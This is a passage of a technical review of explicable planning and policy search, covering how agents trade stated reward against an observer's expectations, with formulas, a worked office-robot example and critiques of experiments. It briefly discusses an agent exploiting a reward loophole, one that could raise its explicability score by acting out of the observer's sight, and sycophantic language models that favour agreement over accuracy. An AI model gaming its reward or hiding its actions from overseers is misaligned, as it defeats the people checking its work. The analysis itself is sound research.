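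Scoring the share of sensible actions also makes planning harder, because a plan's score can rise or fall as actions are added. For example, if a car turns into a parking space, parks and then switches on its indicator, its score is 1 after each of the first two actions but falls to 2/3 after the third. The planner therefore keeps searching after it finds its first complete plan.

In the formal problem, the robot minimizes the cost of its plan plus its distance from the expected plan:

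$$c(\text{plan}) + \delta(\text{plan}, \text{expected plan})$$

If the distance is added to the cost without a weight, the result depends on the units of cost. Say the delivery robot can carry a drink and a laptop on one tray at a cost of 5, or make two trips at a cost of 8. People expect two trips because the drink might spill on the laptop. If the distance can't exceed 1, the robot will always risk the laptop, because a second trip adds 3 to the cost and reduces the distance by at most 1. Kulkarni and colleagues' planner avoids this by looking for more explicable plans within a cost limit. A limit of 8 would allow the two trips.

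### Other plans the agent could have chosen

A distance measure compares the agent's plan only with one expected plan, not with the other plans the agent could have chosen. Sreedharan and colleagues argue that these alternatives matter because a detour is more surprising when the agent could have taken several better routes.

Scoring expectedness as a probability can account for the other routes available. Suppose the observer expects the agent to choose by the noisy-rationality formula with $\beta = 1$, and the agent takes a route whose reward is 2 lower than the best route's. If those are the only two routes, the observer gives the detour a probability of $e^{-2}/(1 + e^{-2})$, about 12%. If there are also five routes with rewards only 1 lower than the best, the detour's probability falls to about 4.5%, though its reward is still 2 lower than the best.

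Sreedharan and colleagues tested this by showing people the same kind of detour on two maps, one of which allowed more routes close to the straight line. On a scale where 10 meant completely surprising, the detour scored 8.2 on the map with more routes and 7.6 on the other (p = 0.04). The difference is in the direction they predicted, but it is small, and the analysis included only 22 people.

Distance and probability are still closely related. Under noisy rationality, the logarithm of a plan's probability falls in proportion to how much more the plan costs than the best one. For a fixed set of available plans, ranking by probability therefore gives the same order as ranking by this extra cost. If the set changes, the two scores may no longer correspond.

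### Deriving Explicable Policy Search

Probabilities also suit tasks in which the same action can have different outcomes. Gong and Zhang use them in Explicable Policy Search, a method for learning a policy that balances the stated reward against the observer's expectation. With $p$ for the agent's distribution over trajectories and $q$ for the one the observer expects, the agent maximizes

$$E_p\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\right] - \lambda\, D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

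The reconciliation weight $\lambda$ sets how much the Kullback-Leibler divergence counts against the discounted rewards. At $\lambda = 0$ the agent ignores the observer's expectations, and as $\lambda$ grows it follows them more closely.

Gong and Zhang considered a simpler score, the average probability that the observer's model gives to the agent's trajectories. An agent that maximized this score would always follow the trajectory she considers most likely, if it could. They rejected this score because they want each trajectory to occur with the probability she assigns it.

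This isn't always what an observer expects. She may give a route a 30% chance because she thinks the robot varies its route, or because she thinks it always takes the same one and doesn't know which. In the second case, a robot that changes its route from day to day will surprise her more than one that doesn't. The divergence can't distinguish between these two kinds of uncertainty.

The next step is to write out both probabilities as products of the starting probability, the dynamics and the policy. The starting probabilities are the same and cancel, and taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

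$$-D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = E_p\left[\sum_t \Big(\ln T_H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) + \ln \pi_H(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)\right]$$

The first two terms measure how likely the observer considered each outcome and each action. They depend on $T_H$, the dynamics she believes in, and $\pi_H$, the policy she expects, and the agent knows neither. The last two terms depend only on the real dynamics and the agent's own policy, so the agent can estimate them from experience.

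Learning $T_H$ and $\pi_H$ separately would be a lot of work. In a grid of 49 squares with four actions, $T_H$ alone has 49 × 4 × 49 = 9,604 entries. Gong and Zhang replace both terms with one surrogate reward, which would need only 196 values in that grid:

$$u(s_t, a_t) = \ln T_H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) + \ln \pi_H(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The agent learns $u$ by showing the observer two clips of its behaviour and asking which she expected more. This is much like Christiano and colleagues' method of learning a reward from comparisons, except that their question was which clip was better. Gong and Zhang assume that she picks clip 1 with probability

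$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \frac{e^{\sum_1 u}}{e^{\sum_1 u} + e^{\sum_2 u}}$$

where each sum runs over the steps in one clip. Because $u$ is made of logarithms of probabilities, $e^{\sum u}$ is the probability she gives to the whole clip. For example, let both clips have two steps. In clip 1 she gave each action and each outcome a probability of 0.9, so the clip has a probability of $0.9^4 \approx 0.656$. In clip 2 she gave each action only 0.3, which makes $(0.3 \times 0.9)^2 \approx 0.073$. She should then choose clip 1 nine times in ten. A neural network adjusts $u$ until these predicted choices fit her real ones as well as possible.

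Gong and Zhang prove that only one surrogate reward reproduces the observer's expected distribution exactly. The sum of $u$ over a trajectory must equal the sum of the logarithms up to a constant, and they argue that the constant must be zero because the equation has to hold for trajectories of every length. Finding this exact function would require fitting every possible pair of trajectories, which they concede isn't feasible, so they normalize the learned rewards to a standard scale instead.

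The two remaining terms become entropies when averaged. Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is:

$$\mathcal{H} = -\sum_x P(x) \ln P(x)$$

A certain outcome has an entropy of 0, and a fair coin toss has 0.69. Putting everything together, the agent maximizes

$$E_p\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(r(s_t, a_t) + \lambda\big(u(s_t, a_t) + \mathcal{H}_T + \mathcal{H}_\pi\big)\Big)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{H}_\pi$ is the entropy of the agent's choice of action, and $\mathcal{H}_T$ is the entropy of what happens next. Many reinforcement-learning methods add $\mathcal{H}_\pi$ to encourage exploration. In this formula it comes from the divergence, and it stops the agent from always taking the action that the observer finds most likely.

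This final form discounts the explicability terms along with the reward, although the original divergence is not discounted. Gong and Zhang describe this form as an approximation. It lets the agent treat everything inside the large brackets as one reward and use a standard learning algorithm, but later surprises count for less.

In the training loop described in Gong and Zhang's supplement, the agent collects experience with its current policy, uses that experience to estimate the real dynamics, and picks pairs of clips for the observer to compare. It then uses the observer's answers to update the surrogate reward and the combined reward to update the policy.

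### What the surrogate reward leaves out

The left side of the equation for $u$ depends only on the state and action, but the dynamics term on the right also depends on the next state. For the woman who thinks that a robot walking along the edge of a stairwell has a one in ten chance of slipping, the dynamics term is $\ln 0.9 \approx -0.11$ if the robot stays upright and $\ln 0.1 \approx -2.30$ if it slips. The surrogate has the same value in both cases, so the equation can't hold exactly for both.

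This is less serious than it looks, because the agent chooses only the action. To compare actions, it needs the average of the dynamics term over what really happens, which depends only on the state and the action. That average is −0.11 on a dry floor, where the robot never slips, and −1.20 on a floor where it slips half the time. But the surrogate now mixes the observer's beliefs with the real dynamics, so if someone wets the floor after training, the old value will be wrong even though her beliefs haven't changed. Fitting her choices between clips also doesn't guarantee that the network will learn this average. A surrogate that also took the next state as input would avoid the mismatch, but it would need more data.

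Events that the observer considers impossible cause a different problem, because they make the divergence infinite. If every available policy carries some risk of such an event, the formula scores them all the same, whether the risk is slight or large. Gong and Zhang's program avoids this by keeping the learned reward within a fixed range, whose lower limit sets the penalty for an impossible event. With a lower limit of −5, for instance, the penalty would be the same as for an event with a probability of about one in 150.

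Sreedharan and colleagues offer a more principled solution. They assume the observer always allows for the possibility that she doesn't understand the agent, perhaps because it has malfunctioned. They represent this possibility with an "unknown" model that gives every behaviour the same small probability. If she thinks this model has a 1% chance of being right, and there are 100 possible behaviours, then even a behaviour that her main model rules out has a probability of 0.0001. The natural logarithm of that is −9.2, so the penalty is heavy but finite.

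They also use the unknown model to define explicability differently, as the probability that the observer can explain the behaviour by some model she already has in mind. This score always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose she starts out 99% confident in her main model, and a behaviour has a probability of 0.0001 under that model and 0.01 under the unknown one. After seeing the behaviour, she would be about evenly split between thinking the agent is doing something rare and thinking she doesn't understand the agent.

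Gong and Zhang note that the entropy of the environment, $\mathcal{H}_T$, can also give the agent an incentive to go to unpredictable places. They explain that where outcomes are mostly random, the agent's choices make less difference, so its trajectory is more likely to match what the observer expects even if its policy doesn't. A passenger might still prefer a car that avoids surfaces where its motion is random.

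In the exact formula, the surrogate cancels this attraction. Suppose an action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability, so $\mathcal{H}_T$ is 0.69. If the observer also expects even odds, the dynamics part of $u$ is −0.69 and the two add up to zero, the highest possible total. If she expects one outcome nine times in ten, the dynamics part averages −1.20 and the total is −0.51, a penalty for her mistaken belief.

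But the agent estimates $\mathcal{H}_T$ and $u$ separately, then normalizes $u$. If normalizing halves the −0.69 to −0.35, the total becomes +0.34, and the agent earns a bonus for gambling on outcomes that the observer already knew were random. It is unclear how often this happens in practice, but a designer could check for it by testing whether the agent seeks out places where the outcome is hard to predict.

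The score also depends on what the observer can see. Gong and Zhang assume she sees every state and action, but note that if she sees less, the comparison should cover only what she sees. Leaving out information can lower the divergence between two distributions but never raise it, so an agent that could choose how much to show her might improve its explicability score by acting out of sight.

### A choice between three routes

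A small invented example shows what the weight $\lambda$ does. An office robot earns a reward when a parcel's tag registers with the delivery system, and earns more if this happens quickly. It can choose from three routes:

- Through the loading bay, a tag reader registers the parcel although nobody receives it. This is the loophole.
- Through the canteen, the robot reaches the recipient fairly quickly. This is the compromise.
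- Along the main corridor, the robot takes the route that the office manager expects, but it is slow.

| Route | Stated reward | Manager's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Loophole | 10 | 0.01 |
| Compromise | 7 | 0.30 |
| Expected | 2 | 0.69 |

Suppose first that the robot must pick one route and always take it. The divergence for a route with probability $q$ is then $-\ln q$, so its total score is $r + \lambda \ln q$:

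- Loophole: $10 - 4.61\lambda$
- Compromise: $7 - 1.20\lambda$
- Expected: $2 - 0.37\lambda$

The robot takes the loophole if $\lambda$ is below about 0.88, the compromise if $\lambda$ is between there and about 6.0, and the corridor if $\lambda$ is higher. The compromise is best over a wide range because the manager finds it thirty times as likely as the loophole, and its stated reward is only 3 lower.

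If the robot may vary its route, it can do better by this score. Let $p_i$ be how often it takes route $i$. It maximizes

$$\sum_i p_i r_i - \lambda \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

To find the best mixture, define $p_i^* = q_i e^{r_i/\lambda} / Z$, where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The score can then be rewritten as

$$\lambda \ln Z - \lambda\, D_{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

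The first part doesn't depend on the robot's choice. The second part is never positive and is zero only if $p = p^*$, so the best policy takes each route with probability proportional to $q_i e^{r_i/\lambda}$. This policy starts from the manager's probabilities and shifts them towards routes with a higher reward.

At $\lambda = 2$, the robot takes the loophole about 11% of the time, the compromise 75% and the expected route 14%. This mixture scores 5.2, compared with 4.6 for always taking the compromise. The robot still uses the loophole eleven times as often as the manager expects.

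Whether this is good depends on the routes' true values, which the formula doesn't include. Suppose the corridor is so crowded at noon that parcels arrive too late to be useful, so the true values of the loophole, the compromise and the expected route are 0, 8 and 1. Or suppose the corridor is clear but people in the canteen keep knocking parcels off the robot, so the values are 0, 5 and 9. In a third case, the recipient now works in the loading bay, so the "loophole" is a good idea that the manager hasn't thought of, and the true values equal the stated rewards. The table gives the average true value of the best mixture in each case.

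| λ | Loophole / compromise / expected | Crowded corridor | Clear corridor | Recipient in loading bay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% / 59% / 1% | 4.8 | 3.1 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 11% / 75% / 14% | 6.1 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 2% / 41% / 57% | 3.9 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Very large | 1% / 30% / 69% | 3.1 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

The best of these four weights is 2 when the corridor is crowded, a very large weight when it is clear, and 1 when the recipient is in the loading bay, even though the stated rewards and the manager's expectation are the same in all three cases.

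Mixing routes also reduces what the robot earns. When the corridor is crowded, always taking the compromise would earn 8, while the mixture would earn at most a little over 6, whatever the weight. When the corridor is clear, always taking it would earn 9, but a robot that matched the manager's expectation perfectly would earn only 7.7, because it would copy her uncertainty and use the other routes 31% of the time. If the manager cares about the result and doesn't need the robot to vary its route, the robot should probably stick to one.

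A weight also can't rule out a route. If the stated reward for the loophole were 20 instead of 10, the robot would take it 95% of the time at $\lambda = 2$, even though the manager still gave that route only a 1% chance. To prevent this, a designer needs a limit that applies however large the reward is, such as a hard bound on how far the agent may depart from familiar behaviour.

### Choosing the weight

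Doubling the probability that the observer assigns to a behaviour adds $\lambda \ln 2$ to its score. At $\lambda = 2$, the robot in the example will give up about 1.4 units of stated reward to take a route that the manager finds twice as likely, and about 4.6 units for one that she finds ten times as likely. Before training begins, a designer can use these amounts to judge whether a value of $\lambda$ is reasonable.

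The effect of a given $\lambda$ depends on the units of the stated reward. If the designer multiplies all three rewards by ten, the task stays the same, but at $\lambda = 2$ the robot will take the loophole almost every time. She has to multiply $\lambda$ by ten as well to restore the old behaviour. Task length also matters, because divergence adds up over the steps. If each step adds 0.05, a ten-step task has a divergence of 0.5 and a 200-step task has 10. When the only large reward comes at the end, the same $\lambda$ will make the agent conform more to expectations on the longer task.

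The scale of the surrogate reward in Explicable Policy Search also depends on how people answer. For the two earlier clips, with probabilities of 0.656 and 0.073, Gong and Zhang's model assumes that the observer picks the likelier one nine times in ten. But she might reasonably pick it almost every time, because she was asked which clip she expected more and the answer is clear to her. If she picks it 99 times in 100, the learned gap between the clips is 4.6 instead of 2.2, and her expectation counts for about twice as much. Normalizing the surrogate then changes the scale again, so a weight of 2 in their experiments doesn't mean the same as a weight of 2 in the office.

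Gong and Zhang chose $\lambda$ by hand. In their supplement, they varied it from 0 to 3 on four simulated maps, and the agent's path moved from the one that earned the most reward towards the one the observer expected. For their main comparison, they used values between 2.0 and 2.8, tuned to show how their method behaves differently from others, and for a driving task they used 2.0. These values illustrate what the method can do but are not evidence that the same balance would serve people best elsewhere. Gong and Zhang recommend setting the weight separately for each kind of task.

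The most cautious choice is to use expectation only to break ties. Sreedharan and colleagues describe an agent that picks, from the plans that are optimal in its own model, the one closest to what the observer expects, so it never gives up stated reward to look normal. They regard it as less deceptive than an agent that behaves as the observer's mistaken model predicts, since it lies only by omission. But if exploiting a loophole in the stated reward earns more than any other plan, this agent will always exploit it.

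A designer needs some information about the true objective to do better than guess. In the office, she could check whether a few parcels reached the right person in time. If parcels sent through the loading bay never arrive, she should raise the weight or, better, correct the reward. If parcels sent along the corridor arrive late because of it, she should lower the weight. She should check again when conditions change, because a weight that suits a crowded corridor at noon may be wrong at three o'clock.

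Gong and Zhang suggest letting the weight vary with the state the agent is in. This could help when something in the state shows whose information is better. For example, a car whose sensors detect ice that its passenger hasn't noticed could, until the road is dry, put less weight on her expectations about braking.

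## What balanced agents did in experiments

Gong and Zhang tested Explicable Policy Search on four simulated maps, where they could choose what the observer got wrong, and then on a driving task with real people. They compared the balanced agent, which weighs the stated reward against the observer's expectation, with agents that follow only one of the two.

### Four maps and a mistaken observer

On each map, the agent moves around a square, seven units to a side, by choosing a direction and a speed. Small random errors disturb every move. The agent earns 100 at the goal, loses 100 if it falls into a pit and loses 1 for every step. It also earns something for each move that brings it closer to the goal. The observer has the same rewards but false beliefs about the dynamics:

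- On maps 1 and 2, the agent has to get past a pit. The observer thinks its movements become less steady near the pit, but they are equally steady everywhere. On map 2 the pit is further down, so the agent can pass it on either side.
- On maps 3 and 4, the agent can take an icy road with a pit at the end or a sandy road. The observer thinks it slips easily on ice and copes well with sand. In fact it is good on ice. Sand can trap it on map 3 but only slows it on map 4.

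The observer was a computer program that answered questions according to these beliefs. Three other agents learned the same tasks. The reward-only agent used soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, and ignored the observer. The expectation-only agent learned from the observer's judgements of which clips were more expected and ignored the stated reward. The third agent used policy shaping, which trains one policy on the reward and another on the observer's judgements, then multiplies the probabilities the two policies give to each action.

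The table shows the average return (the total reward in a run) and explicability score over 100 runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Agent and measure | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 | Map 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, return | 95.53 (1.88) | 94.07 (2.43) | 96.80 (1.16) | 92.37 (1.80) |
| Balanced, explicability | 94.87 (1.95) | 92.10 (2.44) | 94.72 (1.43) | 92.17 (1.86) |
| Reward only, return | 97.46 (1.53) | 95.65 (1.98) | 94.47 (2.77) | 93.27 (2.03) |
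| Reward only, explicability | 92.57 (1.48) | 91.00 (3.15) | 91.88 (3.32) | 90.77 (2.44) |
| Expectation only, return | 74.51 (29.92) | 23.28 (43.71) | −50.76 (56.49) | 26.52 (49.02) |
| Expectation only, explicability | 73.01 (28.75) | 20.94 (43.97) | −50.79 (56.44) | 26.49 (49.03) |
| Policy shaping, return | 93.91 (3.55) | 95.55 (3.17) | −178.76 (63.88) | 90.11 (14.79) |
| Policy shaping, explicability | 89.17 (4.82) | 90.66 (3.94) | −181.46 (63.87) | 90.11 (16.63) |

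The balanced agent has the highest explicability score on every map. It also earned the highest return on map 3, but on map 2 both the best agent and policy shaping earned more than it did. These results don't quite match Gong and Zhang's claim that it always came just behind the best agent on return.

The explicability scores are hard to interpret. Gong and Zhang say they computed the scores from the negative of the divergence, which can't be above zero, yet most are around 90. Every score is also equal to the same agent's return or slightly below it. This would happen if the score were the return minus a penalty for surprise, though Gong and Zhang don't describe it that way. If so, an agent that fails at its task gets a low explicability score even when it does what the observer expects. On map 4, the penalty would be 0.03 for the expectation-only agent and 0.20 for the balanced one, so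 ranking them by penalty alone would reverse their order. The balanced agent ranks as more explicable than the reward-only agent by either score or penalty.

On map 4, an agent can reach the goal safely by the road the observer expects, but the expectation-only agent earned only 26.52, with a huge spread between runs. Its low returns therefore don't measure how much reward an agent loses by conforming. Gong and Zhang explain that when rewards are rare or come late, an agent that learns from comparisons has trouble working out which of its actions mattered. For the same reason, the surrogate reward they learned was too vague to guide an agent alone, but it was still useful as an addition to the stated reward.

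### A detour, a refusal and a concession

On maps 1 and 2, the reward-only agent took the shortest path. The balanced agent detoured around the pit, a path that was neither the most rewarding nor the one the observer expected. The detour lowered its return by 1.93 on map 1 and 1.58 on map 2, about as much as one or two extra steps would. Of all the behavior in the experiments, this detour is the most similar to the zigzagging drone's.

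On map 3, the balanced agent refused to conform and took the icy road. On map 4, it conformed and took the sandy one.

An agent with the same weight can make either choice. Suppose the observer finds the sandy road nine times as likely as the icy one. At $\lambda = 2$, the agent will give up at most about 4.4 points of stated reward to take the sandy road. It conforms if the sandy road earns 3 points less than the icy one, but not if it earns 150 points less, and in that case even a much higher weight wouldn't change its choice.

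On map 4, the balanced agent earned only 0.90 less than the reward-only agent, but conforming probably reduced its reward by more than that. The reward-only agent took the same icy road on maps 3 and 4 and earned 94.47 on one and 93.27 on the other, so differences of about a point may come from chance in training. The balanced agent earned 96.80 on the ice on map 3, about four points more than it earned on the sand on map 4.

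Gong and Zhang also tried an observer with correct beliefs. The balanced agent then behaved like the reward-only agent and learned about as fast, perhaps slightly faster, so considering the observer's expectations did no harm, at least on these maps.

The maps show that the method can do what its designers intended, but they are weaker evidence that it would work with people, because the observer was a program. Nobody checked whether a person would find the detour less surprising than the direct path. The choice of road on map 4 also depended on the hand-tuned weight $\lambda$. With a low enough $\lambda$, the balanced agent would have taken the ice there as well.

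### Why multiplying two policies fails

Policy shaping did about as well as the balanced agent on three maps and disastrously on map 3. Gong and Zhang explain the failure with two policies that disagree about two actions. Let the actions be taking the sand and taking the ice. The expectation policy gives them probabilities of (0.9, 0.1), and the reward policy gives them (0.1, 0.9). Multiplying gives

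$$(0.9 \times 0.1,\; 0.1 \times 0.9) = (0.09,\; 0.09)$$

which becomes (0.5, 0.5) when rescaled to add up to 1. Each policy had a clear preference, but the combined policy tosses a coin between a good road and a trap. On map 3, the agent got stuck, and its average return of −178.76 was worse than the penalty for falling into the pit.

Gong and Zhang say that multiplying the two policies would give (0.5, 0.5) whatever the value of $\lambda$. This is true of plain multiplication, which has no weight. A designer could add a weight, for instance by squaring the expectation policy before multiplying, and the agent would then take the sand nine times in ten. But with the same two pairs of probabilities, it would do this on both map 3 and map 4.

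A probability of 0.9 for the ice doesn't show whether the agent would lose three points or 150 on the sand. A reward policy may give a trap a lower probability than a slow road, but the difference may not be large enough to outweigh the observer's expectation. Explicable Policy Search combines the rewards before it searches for a policy, so the size of the loss still affects which policy it chooses.

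### Braking on sleet

In the driving task, a simulated car follows another along a highway at the same speed until the car in front suddenly slows down. The following car can accelerate, brake, do nothing, or steer left or right. Sleet makes the road slippery, so braking doesn't work well, and the car earns the most reward by immediately steering into the next lane.

Gong and Zhang recruited 15 people online to help train the cars and excluded one who failed an attention check involving a collision. The participants first rated the importance of four features of good driving on a five-point scale. Distance to the car in front scored highest (4.57), followed by staying in lane (3.78), average speed (3.42) and speed relative to nearby cars (3.28). The researchers used these ratings as weights in the stated reward.

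The participants then watched the car brake on a normal road and chose which of several clips matched what they expected on sleet. Twelve of the 14 expected the car to slow down effectively. Gong and Zhang attribute this to availability bias, the tendency to overestimate how likely familiar events are. The clip of successful braking the participants had just seen may have strengthened this bias.

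Next, the participants compared pairs of clips, and the researchers trained the cars on their answers. The main paper says participants judged which behaviour they expected, but the supplement by Gong and Zhang says they chose the behaviour they preferred. The surrogate reward may therefore partly reflect what participants wanted, as well as what they expected.

The researchers then recruited another 15 people, told them the road was sleety, and asked them to rate the trained cars from 1 to 10. Eleven gave valid responses.

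| Car | What it did | Mean rating (standard deviation) | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Braked, then changed lane | 7.6 (2.4) | 11.0 |
| Expectation only | Braked and stayed in lane, getting dangerously close | 5.9 (2.2) | 9.6 |
| Reward only | Changed lane at once | 5.0 (2.3) | 11.9 |

Gong and Zhang report a significant difference among the three cars' ratings (p = 0.037). They tested the 33 ratings as if they came from 33 people, but the same 11 people rated every car. A better test would compare each person's ratings of the three cars, and could give stronger or weaker evidence depending on how consistent people were.

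The overall result also doesn't show which cars differed. If the ratings were independent, the difference between two cars would have a standard error of about 1. Chance would then be unlikely to explain the balanced car's lead of 2.6 over the reward-only car, but could plausibly explain its lead of 1.7 over the expectation-only car.

A more serious problem with using these ratings to judge the compromise is that the raters may have shared the false belief that brakes work well on sleet. Gong and Zhang take the low rating for changing lane at once as a sign that they did. If so, some raters probably liked the balanced car because it braked, although braking was the less effective part of what it did. The ratings show that people found its driving more acceptable, which matters to a passenger, but not that it was safer. A count of collisions for each car would have been better evidence of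 safety.

The raters may also have had a good reason to dislike the sudden lane change, because a real car that swerves on a slippery road can skid. Gong and Zhang made the car's behaviour less predictable on sleet, but their simulator may have left out skidding. It uses a kinematic bicycle model, a simple description of a car's motion that normally assumes the tyres don't slide sideways.

Gong and Zhang tested only one traffic situation, in which braking first left enough time to change lanes. They did not test one where the delay would cause a crash. Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025) say in *Safe Explicable Policy Search* that research on explicable behaviour has done little about safety, especially while an agent is still learning.

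### Partners who act on what they expect

Gong and Zhang's observers only watched, but a person who works alongside an agent acts on her expectations, so they also affect the result. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person and an agent who need both a hydrant and an extinguisher to put out a fire. They can see each other but can't talk. If the agent assumes she will take the hydrant because it is nearest to her, it goes the long way round for the extinguisher. If it assumes she is watching and will adapt, it can head for the hydrant and leave the extinguisher to her, which is more efficient.

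To plan like this, the agent needs a model of how she works out its goal. Yu and colleagues assume that she starts with some probability for each goal $g$ and updates it after every move:

$$P(g \mid \text{moves}) \propto P(g) \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g)$$

Here $\pi(a_t \mid s_t, g)$ is how likely she thinks the agent is to make a move if it has goal $g$. Suppose she starts out thinking the goal is equally likely to be a star or a triangle, and that the agent would move up 60% of the time if it wanted the star and 20% if it wanted the triangle. After one move up, she gives the star a probability of 75%, and after two, 90%.

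Yu and colleagues assume that the observer expects the agent to move as people do, and people don't always take the shortest path. They recorded 190 people playing a grid game and trained a neural network to predict their moves. The network correctly predicted 79% of the moves of people who weren't in its training data, compared with 45% for a model based on everyone taking the shortest path.

In the main game, a person and an agent move around an 8 × 8 grid. They score only if both reach the same kind of goal, such as a star, without colliding. Yu and colleagues trained a self-play agent with copies of itself, a behaviour agent with a simulated person who ignored its actions, and a belief agent with a simulated person who tried to infer its goal. The table gives their average scores in 10,000 simulated games with each kind of partner.

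| Simulated partner | Self-play agent | Behaviour agent | Belief agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the self-play agent | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Person who ignores the agent | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Person who infers its goal | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The belief agent did best with a partner who was trying to interpret its moves, but it did worse than the behaviour agent when its partner ignored it. The approach therefore helps only if people watch and adapt.

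Yu and colleagues had 400 people play 30 games each with one of five agents. These were a self-play agent, a behaviour agent, a belief agent and two agents trained with a wide variety of partners. The belief agent achieved the best team performance by a clear margin (p < 0.0001 against the behaviour agent). In one layout, it moved up at the start to show that it was going for the star, and 10 of its 12 human partners went there too. The self-play agent moved down, which didn't make its goal clear, and only 5 of its 13 partners chose the same goal. In another layout, most agents waited for the person to move first, and the belief agent had no advantage.

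The belief agent gave people a correct expectation instead of just conforming to one they already had. Yu and colleagues call an agent "explicable" if people can easily infer its goal, which Chakraborti and colleagues call legibility. The players had no false beliefs about the dynamics, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent should do when its partner misunderstands the world. But it does show that an agent can sometimes change an expectation without giving up much, rather than having to follow or ignore it.

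In an experiment in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), a robot worked with partners who were either willing to take risks or avoided them, and it assumed either the right attitude or the opposite one. When the assumption was wrong, teams earned less reward and completed fewer tasks, both in simulations and with real people. The robot's actions were also more surprising to its simulated partners.

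### How much conformity people want

These experiments don't show how much people want an agent to conform to their expectations. Some recent studies come closer to showing this, mostly with language models, where conforming means agreeing with the user or helping her the way she likes.

People prefer agents that meet their expectations when the work is equally good. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), participants chose between assistants that respected or ignored how much they wanted an assistant to intervene in their work. They chose the one that respected their preference in 88.3% of the comparisons where the quality of the work was the same.

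Sycophantic agreement also won approval in two experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). Participants rated a sycophantic model's answers 9% higher in quality than a less sycophantic model's, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use the sycophantic model again for similar questions.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, varied the degree of agreement more finely by giving one language model four sets of instructions. The "objective" version put accuracy first and politely disagreed when it had reason to. The baseline had no special instructions. The mildly sycophantic version avoided direct criticism, and the strongly sycophantic version put agreement above factual accuracy. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up with the right answer 81.9% of the time,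 compared with 59.6% for the baseline, 44.7% for the mildly sycophantic version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic version.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, people gave the objective version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline, which already agreed with users a great deal. Making the model agree more also made it much less reliable under pressure.

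In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the versions. Those who used the objective version added the most text, about 15 words on average compared with 7 to 9 for the others. The final emails didn't differ significantly in quality, as graded by another language model. The emails were short complaints about headphones and noisy neighbours, and honest criticism might have helped more on a harder task.

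The lower ratings for the objective version don't prove that people prefer agreement to accuracy. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed the model's tone along with its opinions, so people may have disliked its tone. They also measured accuracy on factual questions and approval in policy discussions, so nobody had to choose between a pleasant answer and a correct one.

Ratings given after a few conversations can also miss effects that take longer to appear. In one of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI every other day for three weeks, while a control group used no AI. The researchers concluded that sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding over time.

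## Limiting how far the agent departs from familiar behaviour

The balanced agents described so far use a weighted sum of the stated reward and the observer's expectation. A designer can instead have the agent maximise one of them and limit how much it may lose on the other.

### Expected behaviour above a floor

*Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2023) describes a robot that delivers a box to a person. She expects it to put the box down at the spot nearest to her, but a water cup stands beside that spot. The robot should do what she expects if the cup is empty, but if the cup is full, knocking it over could cause an electric shock, so the robot should use a spot further away. She may not notice whether the cup is full, in which case she expects the robot to use the nearest spot either way.

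Their method looks for the policy that does best in the person's model of the task, among those that do well enough in the real one:

$$\max_\pi V_H^{\pi}(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{\pi}(s) \ge \delta\, V^{*}(s) \ \text{ in every state } s$$

Here $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the agent's expected return from state $s$ under its own reward and the real dynamics, and $V^{*}(s)$ is the best possible return from that state. $V_H^{\pi}(s)$ is the return under the reward and dynamics the person believes in. The designer chooses $\delta$ between 0 and 1. At $\delta = 0.9$, the agent may give up at most a tenth of the best return, and this limit still holds if something goes wrong halfway through a run.

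The method needs the person's model in advance, and it assumes that she expects whatever would earn the most in that model. It also needs a lot of computing, because even a grid with 16 squares and four actions has over four billion possible policies. Hanni and colleagues discard every action that would break the limit even if the agent behaved perfectly afterwards. They then start from the best policy and make it worse one action at a time until it reaches the limit. At $\delta = 0.85$, this search still evaluated about 274,000 policies and took almost three hours on a laptop. A greedy version, which finds only one of the acceptable policies, evaluated 19 and took less than a second.

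In one simulated task, an agent in a cave earns 30 for each gold coin and 100 for leaving, but loses 100 if a monster catches it. The best policy collects both coins with the monster close behind. The person thinks the agent's movements are unreliable, so she expects it to keep away from the monster and leave with one coin. At $\delta = 0.9$, the agent collected both coins but took a longer path, further from the monster.

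Hanni and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot that fetched a napkin. The user expected it to put the napkin beside her plate, not knowing that a vase blocked its arm. The robot's best plan was to leave the napkin next to the vase. At $\delta = 0.85$, it drove closer to her and put the napkin by the plate. At $\delta = 0.80$, it moved the vase out of the way first. The researchers specified the user's model themselves, so the test doesn't show whether real users would have found either plan less surprising.

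### What a floor and a weight guarantee

*Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015) describes an earlier planning method that minimizes a plan's cost plus $\alpha$ times its distance from the expected plan. Hanni and colleagues object that cost and distance are on different scales, so the designer can't tell from $\alpha$ how much performance the agent might lose. The designer can tell this from a floor on performance.

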